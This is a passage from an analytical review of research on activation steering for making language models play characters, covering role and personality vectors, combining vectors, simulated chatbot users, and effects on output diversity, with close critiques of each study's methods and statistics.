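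This supports the distinction that Bas and Novak draw. But the dog's name was new to the model, so the vector had to contain it, whereas a Curie vector only has to identify someone the model already represents. Golden Gate Claude suggests that this can work, since one direction was enough to make a model act as a particular bridge. That direction was an SAE feature in a much larger model, though, so it may have identified its target more cleanly than an average of a hundred responses would.

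Another attempt to draw out a model's knowledge with vectors gives weaker evidence than the reported gains suggest. In *Designing Role Vectors to Improve LLM Inference Behaviour*, Potertì, Seveso and Mercorio (2025) computed vectors for 29 occupations and tested them on multiple-choice exam questions. In Qwen-7B-Chat, a doctor vector raised accuracy in medicine from 62% to about 65%, and a mathematician vector raised accuracy in mathematics from 24% to about 30%. But the model's original mathematics score was close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and a vector for an electronics technician raised it just as much. Potertì and colleagues also chose the best layer and token position for each role on the same questions they used to report the gains, which inflates them.

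Bas and Novak's explanation fits the pirate less well. They count a pirate's vocabulary as a kind of knowledge, but unlike the facts in a biography, a word like "arr" can appear in the answer to any question. Averaging should therefore preserve the vocabulary as well as it preserves any personality trait, and pirates should have been easy to produce if a lack of knowledge were the only problem.

Two of Bas and Novak's experiments rank archetypes and personality traits in opposite orders. When they varied steering strength, archetypes and matters of style reached the highest peaks, while personality traits peaked lower and declined sooner. In their comparison with prompting, personality traits scored 90.8 and archetypes 67.1. Bas and Novak don't reconcile the two results, but the comparison may have used strengths that suited traits better than archetypes. Public figures did badly in both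 experiments, so the evidence that steering works poorly for them is firmer.

### Other limits of the comparison

Bas and Novak acknowledge that they steered only layer 15 of one small model. A later study of occupations, *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?* (Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad, 2026), is relevant to both limits. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues made vectors for six roles, including a mergers lawyer, a law professor and a cashier. They asked each role 90 questions, 15 of them from its own field, and counted an answer as a success if a judge found it fully in role and coherent.

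When Qwen2.5-7B sampled at the usual level of randomness, steering succeeded on 55.6% of questions from a role's own field, while a role prompt succeeded on 80.0%. On all other questions the two methods performed about equally, at 27.3% and 25.6%. This fits the idea that a vector conveys a lawyer's habits better than a lawyer's expertise. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues offer another possible reason, which they did not test. Their prompts explained in detail how each role reasons about its own field, which could have given prompting an advantage on those questions.

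Steering barely worked on Llama 3.1 8B, the model that Bas and Novak used. At best, it raised the success rate by 7 points, still about 20 points below prompting. An exploratory search of 103 combinations of layer and strength found none that raised the average role score above the unsteered level. Trying more layers might therefore not have improved Bas and Novak's result for the doctor, one of the roles on which steering did much worse than prompting.

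The same study also gives a reason to doubt that lack of knowledge was the main obstacle for Llama. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues built a vector for answering in French in the same way. It turned Qwen's answers into clear French but failed on Llama at every strength, even though Llama can speak French when asked and doing so doesn't depend on facts about a particular person. Some of Llama's trouble with roles may therefore come from how the vectors were built. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues subtracted the model's default answers instead of opposite ones, and they note that other researchers have steered the same Llama model using opposites.

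Bas and Novak also raise the possibility that their judge gives higher scores to caricatures. If so, this would raise scores for personality traits more than for specific people. An "extravert" who shouts with joy in every sentence and ignores the question can still score close to 100 for extraversion. Exaggeration is less likely to produce a high score for Marie Curie, because that score also depends on details of her work and life. A score of 90.8 for personality traits may therefore mean that the trait was easy to detect, even if the character was crude.

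In its most defensible form, their distinction is between traits a character shows in nearly every answer, which a fixed vector can produce, and traits it shows in only a few, which the vector loses. Moods, manners and habits of speech mostly belong to the first group, and biography and expertise mostly belong to the second. A character that needs both will probably require a prompt for the second.

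### Personality in questionnaires and in prose

In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) looked for finer gradations of personality than "extraverted" and "introverted". They used the Big Five, a standard model in psychology that describes people by extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness.

They had Llama 3.3 70B answer a 50-item questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, such as Tony Soprano, and explain each answer. This gave every character a score for each trait and a set of short self-descriptions. The model then answered ordinary questions in a manner consistent with those descriptions while the researchers recorded its activations. For each trait, they fitted the equation

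s = w · a + b

where s is a trait score, a is the average activation for all characters with that score, and b is a constant. The vector w is the direction along which activations best predict the trait. As a measuring instrument it worked well. It separated adjectives associated with the high end of a trait from those associated with the low end, although neither set had been part of the fitting.

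To test steering, Frising and Balcells showed the model ten statements and asked it to choose the five that described it best. Half were extraverted, such as "I am the life of the party", and half were introverted, such as "I don't talk a lot". As the steering strength rose, the model's choices moved from introverted to extraverted statements in a few sudden steps. When the prompt also described an extraverted character, steering had no effect at any strength they tried.

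Steering had little visible effect on open-ended writing. The paper prints the model's descriptions of a difficult decision at five steering strengths. At the most negative strength, the narrator calms an upset friend. With no steering, a young graduate chooses between a job in a new city and staying near family. At the most positive strength, a musician wonders whether to take a steady job to support the family. The plots differ, but all the narrators are reflective and considerate, and none seems especially shy or outgoing.

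*Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) summarizes the study as finding that linear directions make effective probes but weaker steering vectors. That fits the comparison by Blas and colleagues, in which differences of means steered better than probes. Frising and Balcells describe adding the vector at the final token of the input. If they did not also add it at each token the model wrote, the model would have chosen its statements right after the vector was added, but written the third paragraph of a story long after. They judged the stories only by reading them, so they could have missed a small effect.

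These details may explain why Bas and Novak reported such high scores for the same five traits in written answers. They derived their vectors from prompts that told the model to show a trait or its opposite, which encourages exaggerated portrayals. Frising and Balcells averaged over hundreds of characters who were often only moderately extraverted or agreeable and differed in every other respect. Nobody has shown that a vector can produce an extravert who is both recognisable and subtle over several pages.

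### When talk and choices come apart

A character is more convincing if its actions match its words. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) tested for this consistency with games from experimental economics, in which a player's choice is a number that anyone can check. They computed an altruism vector for Qwen 2.5-7B from its answers to 50 moral dilemmas, then had the model play and explain its decisions.

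In the Dictator Game, a player receives $100 and decides how much to give to someone who has no say. The unsteered model gave $15 on average. With the altruism vector added at a strength of 3, it gave up to $55. Its reasoning also changed. The word "utility" appeared 1.5 times per answer when the vector was subtracted at the same strength, but almost never appeared when the vector was added.

In other games, the model's words matched its actions less closely. In the Apology Game, the player has caused another person to lose $100 and decides how much to pay back. Between no steering and a steering strength of 5, the judge's altruism rating tripled but the payment rose by only half, so a score based on the text alone would have overstated the change in behavior.

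In one version of the Trust Game, a partner has previously kept all the money that the player sent to be invested. As the strength of a forgiveness vector increased, the model spoke more warmly of second chances but sent less money. It proposed small amounts, around $30, as a careful way of "rebuilding confidence", and the judge rated this language as very forgiving. The combination makes some sense, because someone who thinks hard about repairing trust may well be more cautious than someone who has hardly noticed that it was broken.

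Sun and Zhang made separate vectors for being altruistic and for expecting altruism from others. When the model had to predict another player's generosity, its predictions responded more to the expectation vector than to the vector for its own altruism. A character who gives freely but expects nothing back may therefore need two vectors.

*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) reported a larger test, which found an even wider gap between how models described themselves and how they acted. It studied boldness in four open models of seven or eight billion parameters. The models answered two questionnaires about themselves and played two games of risk, one about turning over cards and one about pumping up a balloon. Some of the vectors came from descriptions of a risk-loving or adventurous person, and one of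 these vectors was made much like a persona vector. Others came from the models' own play, by contrasting situations in which a model turned over many cards with ones in which it turned over few.

Kocielnik and colleagues counted an effect only if it was well beyond what random directions produced. Vectors from descriptions, the usual method, changed the models' questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests but changed their choices in none of 40. A model steered towards boldness this way would describe itself as bold but play as before. Vectors from the models' own play changed their choices in all 16 tests but had only weak, inconsistent effects on the questionnaires. Raising the steering strength did not remove this difference.

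Prompted characters have a similar weakness. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) describes experiments that gave models agreeable or self-controlled personas and compared their self-descriptions with how much they flattered users or took risks. Kocielnik and colleagues cite earlier work with prompts as evidence that broad personality profiles often fail to match behaviour. Their own results show that intervening inside the model does not remove the mismatch.

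It is unclear why the altruism vector changed real choices when descriptions of boldness did not, but the source of the vector may be the reason. Sun and Zhang's dilemmas were about giving and helping, and their prompts told the model to recommend generous actions, so the examples already resembled the decisions in the games, whereas the descriptions of a bold person never mentioned cards or balloons. Sun and Zhang also reported no comparison with random directions, so some of the change in their games may have come from disturbing the model, which steering in any direction could do.

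Given these results, a high questionnaire score is poor evidence that a steered model will make decisions in character. The steered Llama that scored close to the maximum on Feng and colleagues' personality test might still make much the same decisions as the ordinary one. This may hardly matter for dialogue in a novel, because the author decides what happens. But a simulated customer has to decide for itself whether to take the risk or abandon the purchase, so a tester would probably do better with a vector made from examples of those choices. Even that vector may not carry over well to other situations, since the vectors from the models' own play kept only 7% of their effect when Kocielnik and colleagues moved them from one game to the other.

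## Building a character from several vectors

A character usually needs more than one trait. An anxious clerk, for instance, may also be careless and talkative. The obvious way to produce such a character is to add several trait vectors to the residual stream at once:

h ← h + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + …

Combining vectors has so far worked for some pairs of traits and failed for many others. If it worked reliably, a researcher could compute a few dozen vectors and combine them into thousands of characters.

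### When two vectors overlap

Suppose activations had only two numbers, and the vector for nervousness was (5, 0). If a researcher adds a vector for carelessness, also of length 5, the result depends on the angle between the two vectors.

| Carelessness vector | Cosine similarity with (5, 0) | Sum | Movement along each vector | Length of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 5) | 0 | (5, 5) | 5 | 7.1 |
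| (3, 4) | 0.6 | (8, 4) | 8 | 8.9 |
| (−3, 4) | −0.6 | (2, 4) | 2 | 4.5 |

In the first row, the vectors are orthogonal (at right angles), so each trait gets the same push it would get alone. In the second, they overlap, so each trait gets 60% more push than intended. In the third, they partly oppose each other, so each trait gets less than half the intended push. In general, if θ is the angle between the vectors, adding α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ moves the activation along v₁ by α₁|v₁| + α₂|v₂| cos θ.

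A common remedy is to subtract from the second vector its component along the first. This turns (3, 4) into (0, 4), and the new sum, (5, 4), moves the activation by 5 along the nervousness vector and 6.2 along the original carelessness vector. But if the second vector is (−3, 4), the remedy also turns it into (0, 4), and the same sum moves the activation by only 0.2 along (−3, 4). When traits oppose each other, this remedy preserves the first but weakens the second.

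In practice, trait vectors overlap. Feng and colleagues found that their vectors for nervousness and carelessness pointed partly in the same direction, perhaps because people often write about anxious characters as distracted or clumsy. Adding vectors has a drawback even when they are orthogonal, since the sum of four of equal length is twice as long as any one of them. The sum may also affect later layers in ways that researchers can't predict from the angles between the vectors, so they have to test combinations on actual text.

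### All the pairs of nineteen traits

Zeng and colleagues ran the broadest test of this kind, using the nineteen general traits from their survey. Nineteen traits make 19 × 18 / 2 = 171 pairs. For each pair, they added both vectors to Qwen3-8B at layer 20, each at their maximum strength of 2.5, and compared each trait's score with the highest score its vector had reached alone. They sorted the pairs into three kinds:

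- A pair is constructive if both traits score at least 50 and neither falls by more than 20 points.
- A pair is dominant if one trait scores at least 50 while the other falls by more than 20 points.
- A pair is destructive if both traits fall by more than 20 points.

The table divides the pairs by whether each trait was natural, meaning the model already showed it strongly, or steerable.

| Traits in the pair | Pairs | Constructive | Dominant | Destructive | Mean sum of the two scores |
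|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both natural | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 171.5 |
| One natural, one steerable | 48 | 26 | 22 | 0 | 118.9 |
| Both steerable | 120 | 35 | 45 | 40 | 71.0 |
| All pairs | 171 | 64 (37%) | 67 (39%) | 40 (23%) | 86.2 |

The kinds overlap somewhat. If both traits fell from 95 to 70, the pair would fit the definitions of dominant and destructive equally well.

No pair with a natural trait was destructive. Zeng and colleagues describe the natural trait as an anchor. These pairs probably held up because Qwen is conscientious and talkative without steering, so those traits don't depend on their vectors, and the other vector would have to suppress them for the pair to collapse. The finding is less useful for building characters because in the 22 dominant pairs, the steerable trait gave way, and that is the trait a researcher would have wanted to add. The finding also depends on only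 three natural traits, which account for all 51 of these pairs.

Some destructive pairs combine traits that a novelist might want together and that hardly contradict each other, such as angry with evil and evil with sarcastic. On average, the vectors in destructive pairs were more alike (cosine similarity 0.24) than those in constructive pairs (0.13) or dominant ones (−0.02). In the two-number example, overlapping vectors pushed each trait too far, and Bas and Novak found that trait expression falls once the strength passes a peak. Perhaps anger and evil collapsed because the combined push was too strong. Repeating the test at half the strength would help check this explanation, but Zeng and colleagues tested pairs only at the maximum strength. They reasonably conclude that similarity alone is a poor guide to which pairs will work.

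### Vector arithmetic

Feng and colleagues are more optimistic. They computed a vector for each end of the Big Five traits, such as outgoing and solitary for extraversion, and argue that personality follows the rules of arithmetic. When they added the outgoing and compassionate vectors, Qwen2.5-7B scored higher on both extraversion and agreeableness. Extraversion stayed high but agreeableness fell when they subtracted the compassionate vector instead of adding it.

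In a closer test, they held the outgoing vector at a strength of 1 and varied the compassionate one from −1 to 2. At layer 20, agreeableness rose from 85.3 to 98.4, while extraversion moved only from 84.2 to 86.1. They take this as evidence that the two vectors act independently. But the unsteered model already scored 90.8 for compassion, so this pair includes a default trait, and such pairs were the easy case in the study of 171 pairs. Combining nervousness and carelessness would have been a harder test. Their score of 9.60 on the personality test, close to the 9.61 for fine-tuning, comes from steering one trait at a time, so it doesn't measure how well traits combine.

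They also built a system that changes the mixture during a conversation. Before each reply, the model outputs a strength between −2 and 2 for each of the Big Five traits, based on the situation. The system ignores small values and adds the remaining vectors. On 800 scenarios, an LLM judge preferred the steered reply to the unsteered one in 73% to 91% of comparisons, depending on the model.

In one scenario, an association invites Marcus, an overworked food truck owner, to its weekly meetings. The unsteered reply opens by thanking the association for reaching out. The steered reply begins "Yeah, yeah, I hear you" and complains about the generator and the health inspector. The steered reply is clearly the better portrait of a man under stress, but Feng and colleagues attribute the change to suppressing a single trait, conscientiousness. The steered model also had an extra step to think about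 the scene, so we can't tell from the win rates how much mixing vectors contributed.

### Vectors trained in sequence

A vector added at one layer changes the activations that all later layers receive. A second vector added at a later layer therefore acts on activations unlike the ones used to compute it. Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, tried to correct for this by computing the vectors in order. They trained the first as an ordinary probe. They trained the second on a mixture of normal activations and activations that the first vector had shifted by random amounts, and did the same for each later vector. This trains each new probe to use a direction that still separates high from low scorers when the earlier vectors are active.

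One test of the method used Llama 3 8B and a difficult character who is extraverted, anxious and disagreeable. Each trait is scored from 1 to 5. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts the text, and a large rise usually means the text is becoming garbled.

| Method | Extraversion (aim: high) | Neuroticism (aim: high) | Agreeableness (aim: low) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
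| No steering | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 | 9.95 |
| Vectors trained separately | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 | 27.16 |
| Vectors trained in sequence | 4.20 | 4.10 | 2.62 | 14.54 |
| Randomly chosen layers | 3.30 | 2.92 | 3.83 | 14.79 |

Training the vectors in sequence made a large difference, and so did the choice of layers, since the traits barely changed when layers were picked at random. However, the separately trained vectors may be an unusually weak baseline because they were probes, and Blas and colleagues found that differences of means steered better than probes.

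Hoppe and colleagues also tested the character only through self-descriptions. The model responded to statements such as "I see myself as someone who is talkative" in at most 20 tokens. Given Kocielnik and colleagues' results on self-descriptions, these scores don't show that the model would behave like an anxious, disagreeable extravert in a scene. Hoppe and colleagues also acknowledge that the highest safe strength for each trait falls as they add more traits.

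### Averaging role vectors

Another way to keep the total shift small is to average the vectors. In *BILLY*, Pai, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this with vectors for roles such as a creative professional and an environmentalist. They wanted one model to produce the range of ideas that a group discussion might, and tested it on creativity exercises such as finding unusual uses for a mug.

The averaged vector raised originality, which an LLM judge scored out of 5. When Llama 3.1 8B listed things that fit a description, such as square things, its score rose from 2.57 to 4.53. Eleven volunteers also rated the steered answers higher on all four kinds of exercise, but by a smaller margin. On unusual uses for objects, for example, they gave the unsteered model 3.11 and the steered one 3.67.

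It is less clear that the mixture itself caused the improvement. Originality rose as Pai and colleagues increased the number of vectors from one to three, but adding up to four more brought no significant gain. Every combination that included the creative professional vector scored very well, so this one vector may have caused most of the improvement.

Pai and colleagues' best evidence of a real mixture is an answer about redesigning a hospital. With the environmentalist vector alone, the model proposed community gardens. With the creative vector alone, it proposed a "Bioluminous Biome" of radiant forests and crystalline geodes. With both, it proposed "Fractal Forests", gardens inside glass domes that bathe visitors in "iridescent mosaics". They suggest that one vector supplied the content and the other the style. That describes this answer fairly, but the style resembles the theatrical voice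 that Lu and colleagues got by steering far from the Assistant. A judge looking for originality would probably reward that voice whether or not it suited a creative professional.

### Too strong or too faint

Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, compared several ways of combining vectors on the same material. They used 36 vectors for writing styles, including sarcasm, formality and rhyme. They tuned the layer and strength for each style alone, then combined the vectors two at a time. The table gives average trait expression with two vectors, the change from using one, and coherence, all on 100-point scales.

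| How the vectors were combined | Qwen2.5-7B: expression | Coherence | Llama 3.1 8B: expression | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made orthogonal, then added | 46.8 (−28.5) | 36.8 | 56.5 (−15.7) | 56.0 |
| Added at different layers | 49.9 (−26.6) | 40.5 | 53.0 (−18.9) | 47.7 |
| Averaged at their tuned strengths | 45.4 (−29.9) | 47.9 | 52.3 (−19.9) | 65.0 |
| Scaled to equal length and averaged, layer 16 | 36.5 (−40.1) | 97.0 | 46.2 (−25.7) | 94.5 |
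| Scaled to equal length and averaged, layer 20 | 56.4 (−20.1) | 75.9 | 49.2 (−22.7) | 87.6 |

Every method lost at least 15 points of expression. Subbiah and colleagues treat a coherence score below 75 as a failure, and only the equal-length averages passed. Making the vectors orthogonal did not restore coherence, which suggests that overlap was not the main problem. Using different layers did not help either, although *SYNC* (2026), summarizing earlier work, reports that it reduces interference.

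The size of the combined shift seems a more likely cause. Adding vectors makes the shift longer with each trait. Averaging N orthogonal vectors of equal length makes it shorter by a factor of √N and leaves each trait with only 1/N of its push. This fits the results of Subbiah and colleagues, who combined up to four styles on summaries and emails. Averages of equal-length vectors became more coherent as they added styles, but with four, most methods no longer produced the styles at all. They kept the strength fixed as the number of vectors grew, so better tuning might recover some of the loss. Contradictory requests are unlikely to explain it, because the styles came in sets that a single user might plausibly want together.

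### Traits that move together

Even a single vector can also change traits it wasn't meant to change. Blas and colleagues steered 13 models along each of the Big Five personality traits in ten steps and scored all five traits at every step. Their summary measure of the side effects, "leakage", was 0.4 in Qwen3-8B and 0.7 in Qwen3-1.7B.

They describe leakage as how far the other traits move per unit of steering, but they calculated it from correlations, which measure how consistently two scores move together. If extraversion rose from 1 to 5 while openness rose in step from 3.0 to only 3.2, the correlation would be 1. They also kept only trends that were close to linear (R² of at least 0.75), and any two such trends have a correlation of at least 0.5 in absolute value. Averaging the results of steering towards and away from a trait can lower the figure, but high leakage was still likely however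 small the side effects were.

In the same experiment, Blas and colleagues found that 96% of the trends were roughly linear among the traits they steered, compared with 56% among the traits they didn't. Changing one trait therefore usually changed others steadily too, though these figures don't show by how much.

Some side effects would make a character more believable, because traits go together in people too. For example, agreeable people tend to be more conscientious, and anxious people less so. The models reproduced the first pattern in 10 of 13 cases but the second in only one. Across all four patterns that Blas and colleagues checked, 46% of cases matched. That is fairly good for a strict test, which required four separate correlations to all have the right sign. Still, a writer can't count on a steered character's unplanned traits being the ones a person would have.

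The overlap can be large enough to make a vector's name misleading. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports on five vectors for how an AI agent works, including persistence and caution about risk. All five mainly made the model act more independently and defer less to the user, so combining them would mostly strengthen that one trait. The persistence vector, for example, changed independence by 1.29 standard deviations and persistence by only 0.52.

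### A joint target compared with a sum

Separate persona vectors for two traits might also miss something that belongs only to their combination. A person who is both imaginative and rigorously logical may think in a way that neither trait describes. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* tests for this by computing a vector for the combination directly. Its traits are Jung's eight "functions", such as introverted thinking and extroverted intuition. Psychologists dispute this scheme, and the study uses it only as a set of labels.

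The researchers had models play more than 2,100 fictional characters and answer a questionnaire about the functions. For a joint target, they added each character's two scores together, took the ten highest and ten lowest characters, and computed the difference of means between the two groups. They then looked for the weights w₁ and w₂ that brought the sum of the two single vectors closest to this joint vector:

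u₁₂ = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + r

The joint vector has length 1, so the remainder's length, r, would be 0 if the sum captured everything and 1 if it captured nothing.

| Vectors used to rebuild the joint vector | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own two traits | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Two unrelated traits | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.38 |

The best sum of single vectors has a cosine similarity of about 0.93 with the joint vector (√(1 − 0.38²), where 0.38 is the remainder). This is a closer match than suggested by the study's conclusion that single vectors capture part of a joint target but leave a substantial remainder. Some of the remainder may also be noise, since each group had only ten characters and a different ten would have given a somewhat different vector. But the match could look better than it should if characters who score highly on both traits appear in the single groups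 as well as the joint one.

Some combinations fitted much worse than others. For introverted sensing with extroverted intuition, the remainder was between 0.60 and 0.68 in all three models. The remainder's effect on a model's writing is unknown, because the researchers did not steer with the fitted sums. They did steer Llama with one joint vector, for introverted thinking and extroverted intuition, and it changed both scores.

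### Which characters a sum can produce

The most promising characters for this method have two or three traits that show in nearly every reply, including at least one the model already has. A talkative, conscientious clerk who is also somewhat gloomy would be sensible to try. An angry villain is riskier, even though the traits seem to belong together, and a character with four added traits will probably come out either garbled or faint. A role that supplies subject matter may combine well with one that supplies a manner of speaking, as in the hospital example, but that example is only a single reply to one question.

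A fixed sum of vectors also can't produce a trait that depends on the situation. For example, the tired nurse missing from Lu and colleagues' list of roles is polite at work and sharp with her sister. If the vector for rudeness is v and the one for politeness is roughly −v, adding both at equal strength makes them nearly cancel, and she is neither polite nor rude. Playing her requires switching between the politeness vector when she is at work and the rudeness vector when she talks to her sister.

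Feng and colleagues' system can do this in principle, because it chooses new strengths for each reply. Blas and colleagues switched vectors even faster, within a single essay about *Finding Nemo*. While a vector for sadism was active, Llama 3.1 8B described Nemo's father as relishing the suffering of others. After they replaced it with another vector, the model went back to describing him rescuing his son. Switching avoids most of the interference between traits because only one vector is active at a time. However, a person, a program or the model itself has to decide when the nurse should lose her temper.

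## Whether steering makes output more varied and more lifelike

A steered character can score well on every intended trait and still not sound like a person. Simulated chatbot users offer the clearest test of whether steering can make a non-Assistant speaker lifelike, because their messages, unlike a steered pirate's, can be compared with millions written by real users. Jeong and colleagues ran such a test in September 2026, mostly on Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 9B.

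### A vector for the user's side of a conversation

Jeong and colleagues computed their vector from written reflections on conversations rather than from ordinary dialogue turns, because tuned models take the assistant's side by default. They drew 720 conversations from a public collection of chatbot logs, 30 from each of 24 categories such as programming and creative ideas. Qwen wrote two paragraphs reflecting on each conversation, one from the user's perspective and one from the assistant's. Because both concern the same conversation, the topic should cancel out in the subtraction that produces the vector. The researchers repeated this with three wordings of the instruction and discarded reflections that an LLM judge found did not represent the role.

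The user-role vector, v, is a difference of means like a trait vector, but it uses only the activation at the first token of each reflection. To steer, the researchers add a shift in proportion to the length of the activation at each token:

h ← h + α|h| v/|v|

A strength of α = 0.3 therefore means a shift 30% as long as the activation itself.

The reflections do not sound much like users. In one about congratulating a graduate, the supposed user concludes that the gift matters less than "genuine recognition". This matters less because the activation comes from the first token, before the model has written much in either voice. The vector probably captures what the model represents when told to take the user's side, more than how it writes afterwards.

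### Writing and leaving like a user

In the simplest test, the model wrote an opening request for each of 100 tasks, with no instruction to act as a user. A judge scored the requests from 1 to 5 for brevity, informality and how little information they gave at once. The average was 1.51 without steering and 3.76 at α = 0.3. Steering towards the assistant lowered it to 1.05. Steering with the vector also produced higher scores than a prompt asking for a message that a real person would send. Real users' messages from a separate set of chats averaged 4.07.

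Thirty people rated a sample of the requests and agreed about the direction of the change, with ratings rising from 2.23 without steering to 3.77 at α = 0.3. The judge's informality score is less dependable than the rest because, at the same layer and strength, it was 3.66 in the main experiment but 1.50 in the sample for human raters.

The messages were shorter partly because the simulator copied from the task description. A measure of how much of each message repeats the task description, in the same order, rose from 0.30 at α = 0.1 to 0.63 at α = 0.3. Kang and colleagues found that unsteered simulators also repeat the wording of their brief, so steering made the simulator less like a real user in this respect.

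A second test measured how often a model predicted that a user would give up. Jeong and colleagues used 735 real conversations, each eight turns long. In 100 of them, the user got what they wanted. In the others, the user left after a failure, such as a refusal or an invented fact. After each of the assistant's replies, Qwen predicted whether the user would continue or leave. It predicted leaving in 48% of cases without steering and 67% at α = 0.3. With Llama 3.1 8B, the rate rose from 15% to 53%.

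Steering hardly improved Qwen's predictions of when users would leave. Every user left after the eighth turn, so picking a turn at random would have been right 12.5% of the time. Qwen was right 4.4% of the time without steering and 5.9% at best with it. At α = 0.3, it predicted that about 15% of users would leave after the first turn.

The steered model also distinguished less between good and bad conversations. Without steering, it predicted leaving in 52% of the conversations that ended in failure and 27% of those that ended well. At α = 0.3, the figures were 69% and 56%, so the gap fell from 25 percentage points to 13. Such a simulated user is not much help in finding the assistant's faults, because it leaves more often and its leaving depends less on what the assistant did.

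### Exaggerated users and blurred profiles

Jeong and colleagues then had Qwen play a confused student in maths tutoring sessions and compared each session with a real student's session on the same problem. A judge scored their similarity from 1 to 5. Steering raised the score only from 2.61 to 2.73. All of the gain was in writing style, which rose from 2.10 to 2.33. The score for how the student approached the problem stayed at 3.13.

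Detailed prompting reached 3.50. This comparison gives prompting an advantage, because the prompt described the same student whose session the judge used for comparison, including the length of that student's messages, while steering had no such information. But prompting still reached 2.88 without any description of the student, using only an instruction about message length and a request to reason first. Someone who knows even a little about the person they want to simulate should probably put what they know in the prompt.

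To find out why behaviour had not become more similar, the researchers counted how often the students' messages showed four signs of struggle.

| | Doubt | Misunderstanding | Mistake | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human students | 33.7% | 21.5% | 9.7% | 37.1% |
| Qwen without steering | 39.4% | 3.6% | 12.7% | 75.1% |
| Qwen at α = 0.3 | 57.2% | 18.9% | 24.7% | 73.2% |

Steering pushed doubt and mistakes far beyond the human level. The prompt had already told the model to be confused, and the vector seems to have amplified that instruction. Jeong and colleagues report that the steered model exaggerated these behaviours by 17.9 percentage points on average, but half of that figure comes from questions, which were just as excessive before steering. Misunderstanding, however, became much more realistic. A single steering strength can't correct all four behaviours, because each starts at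 a different distance from the human level and responds to the vector to a different degree.

Steering also did poorly at imitating individual students. When the prompt described how a particular student wrote, steering at α = 0.3 lowered similarity to that student from 3.49 to 3.20. When it described how the student approached problems, similarity rose slightly at α = 0.1, from 3.19 to 3.24, then fell to 2.97 at α = 0.3.

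A judge also ranked four versions of each session by how clearly they showed each feature of the student's profile. The most strongly steered version came last 38% of the time for writing style and 39% for behaviour, compared with the 25% expected if steering made no difference. It ranked much worse on punctuation and filler words. Sentence complexity was one of the few exceptions, perhaps because many of the real students wrote simple sentences and the vector pushes all the output towards simple sentences.

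This is to be expected from a vector that averages over many users. It adds the same push to a student who writes carefully as to one who writes in fragments, so both move towards a common type. The vector also pointed away from most trait vectors typical of an assistant, such as cooperative and rational, but slightly towards the one for "generic", defined as lacking a distinctive personal style, which is a further hint of this effect.

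The vector may be more useful for measurement than for steering. Across 3,150 unsteered sessions, the simulated student resembled the real one more closely when the model's activations pointed more strongly along the vector (correlation 0.43, and 0.52 for writing style alone). In longer conversations, the activations pointed less and less towards the user's side. A tester could watch for that decline and restart or re-prompt a simulator that is reverting to an assistant, avoiding the exaggeration that steering causes.

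### Variety between characters and within one

Steering can affect two of the three senses of range, reach and variety within a character, in opposite ways. A tester who simulates a hundred customers wants them to differ from one another, which is closer to reach. Variety within a character matters to a novelist who wants one talkative pirate to greet each visitor differently. A measure computed on all the outputs together mixes the two.

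Suppose that two simulated customers each write two messages, and consider only the length. The first customer writes 4 and 6 words, and the second writes 24 and 26. The variance of all four lengths is 101. It splits into the average variance within each customer, which is 1, and the variance between the customers' averages, which is 100:

total variance = variance within + variance between

Now suppose steering makes both customers terse, so that the first writes messages of 3 and 7 words and the second writes messages of 5 and 9. The total variance falls to 5, of which 4 is within customers and 1 is between them. Each customer has become less predictable, but the two are now hard to tell apart.

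The blurred profiles mean that the characters differ less from one another. Jeong and colleagues did not measure how much one steered user varies when the same moment in a conversation is repeated, so their results don't show whether the vector makes each user more or less repetitive.

### What stronger steering does to a set of outputs

Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues measured diversity directly in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (May 2026), because they wanted varied examples of bad behaviour for training safety classifiers. They steered the 7B and 32B versions of OLMo-2, an open model, towards four faults: toxicity, sycophancy, inventing facts and contradicting a supplied document. They computed each vector in four ways and tried ten strengths. At each strength, the model gave one response of up to 256 tokens to each of 100 prompts.

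Diversity within a single response was measured by how long the text continues before its vocabulary becomes repetitive. Diversity across the 100 responses was measured by compressing them all together, as a zip program would. The more the text shrinks, the more the responses repeat the same strings.

Diversity across the set of responses fell as steering strength rose in seven of the eight combinations of model and fault, with correlations as strong as −0.93. The exception was sycophancy in the smaller model, where the correlation was +0.73. Diversity within single responses also fell in most cases, but its correlation with strength was close to zero for two of the four faults. Deshpande and colleagues conclude that steering harms diversity across the set more. They note that post-training similarly makes a model's answers more alike while each one still has a varied vocabulary, but they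 leave open whether the cause is the same.

The correlations can't establish the comparison, however. The figures for single responses use 1,000 individual texts, which vary for many reasons besides steering. The figures for sets use ten values, one per strength, each computed from 100 texts, so much of that random variation has averaged out. If individual responses had a correlation of r = −0.2 with strength, the averages of 100 responses at each strength would have a correlation of about

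r′ = −√(100r² / (1 + 99r²)) ≈ −0.90

with no difference in the size of the effect. The evidence that stronger steering usually makes the set more repetitive is good. The evidence that it affects the set more than the single response is weak.

Steering may make output less varied. Adding the same vector to two activations leaves the difference between them unchanged, since (h₁ + αv) − (h₂ + αv) = h₁ − h₂, but variety can still fall later, when the model turns activations into probabilities for the next token. Suppose ten opening words are equally likely, and the vector raises the logit of one of them by 3. This multiplies the word's odds by e³, or about 20, so its probability rises from 10% to 20/29, or 69%. The chance that two responses open with the same word rises from 10% to 49%.

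Each response can still use many different words, but the responses now have more words in common. This could explain why tapestries appear in so many of Lu and colleagues' steered responses.

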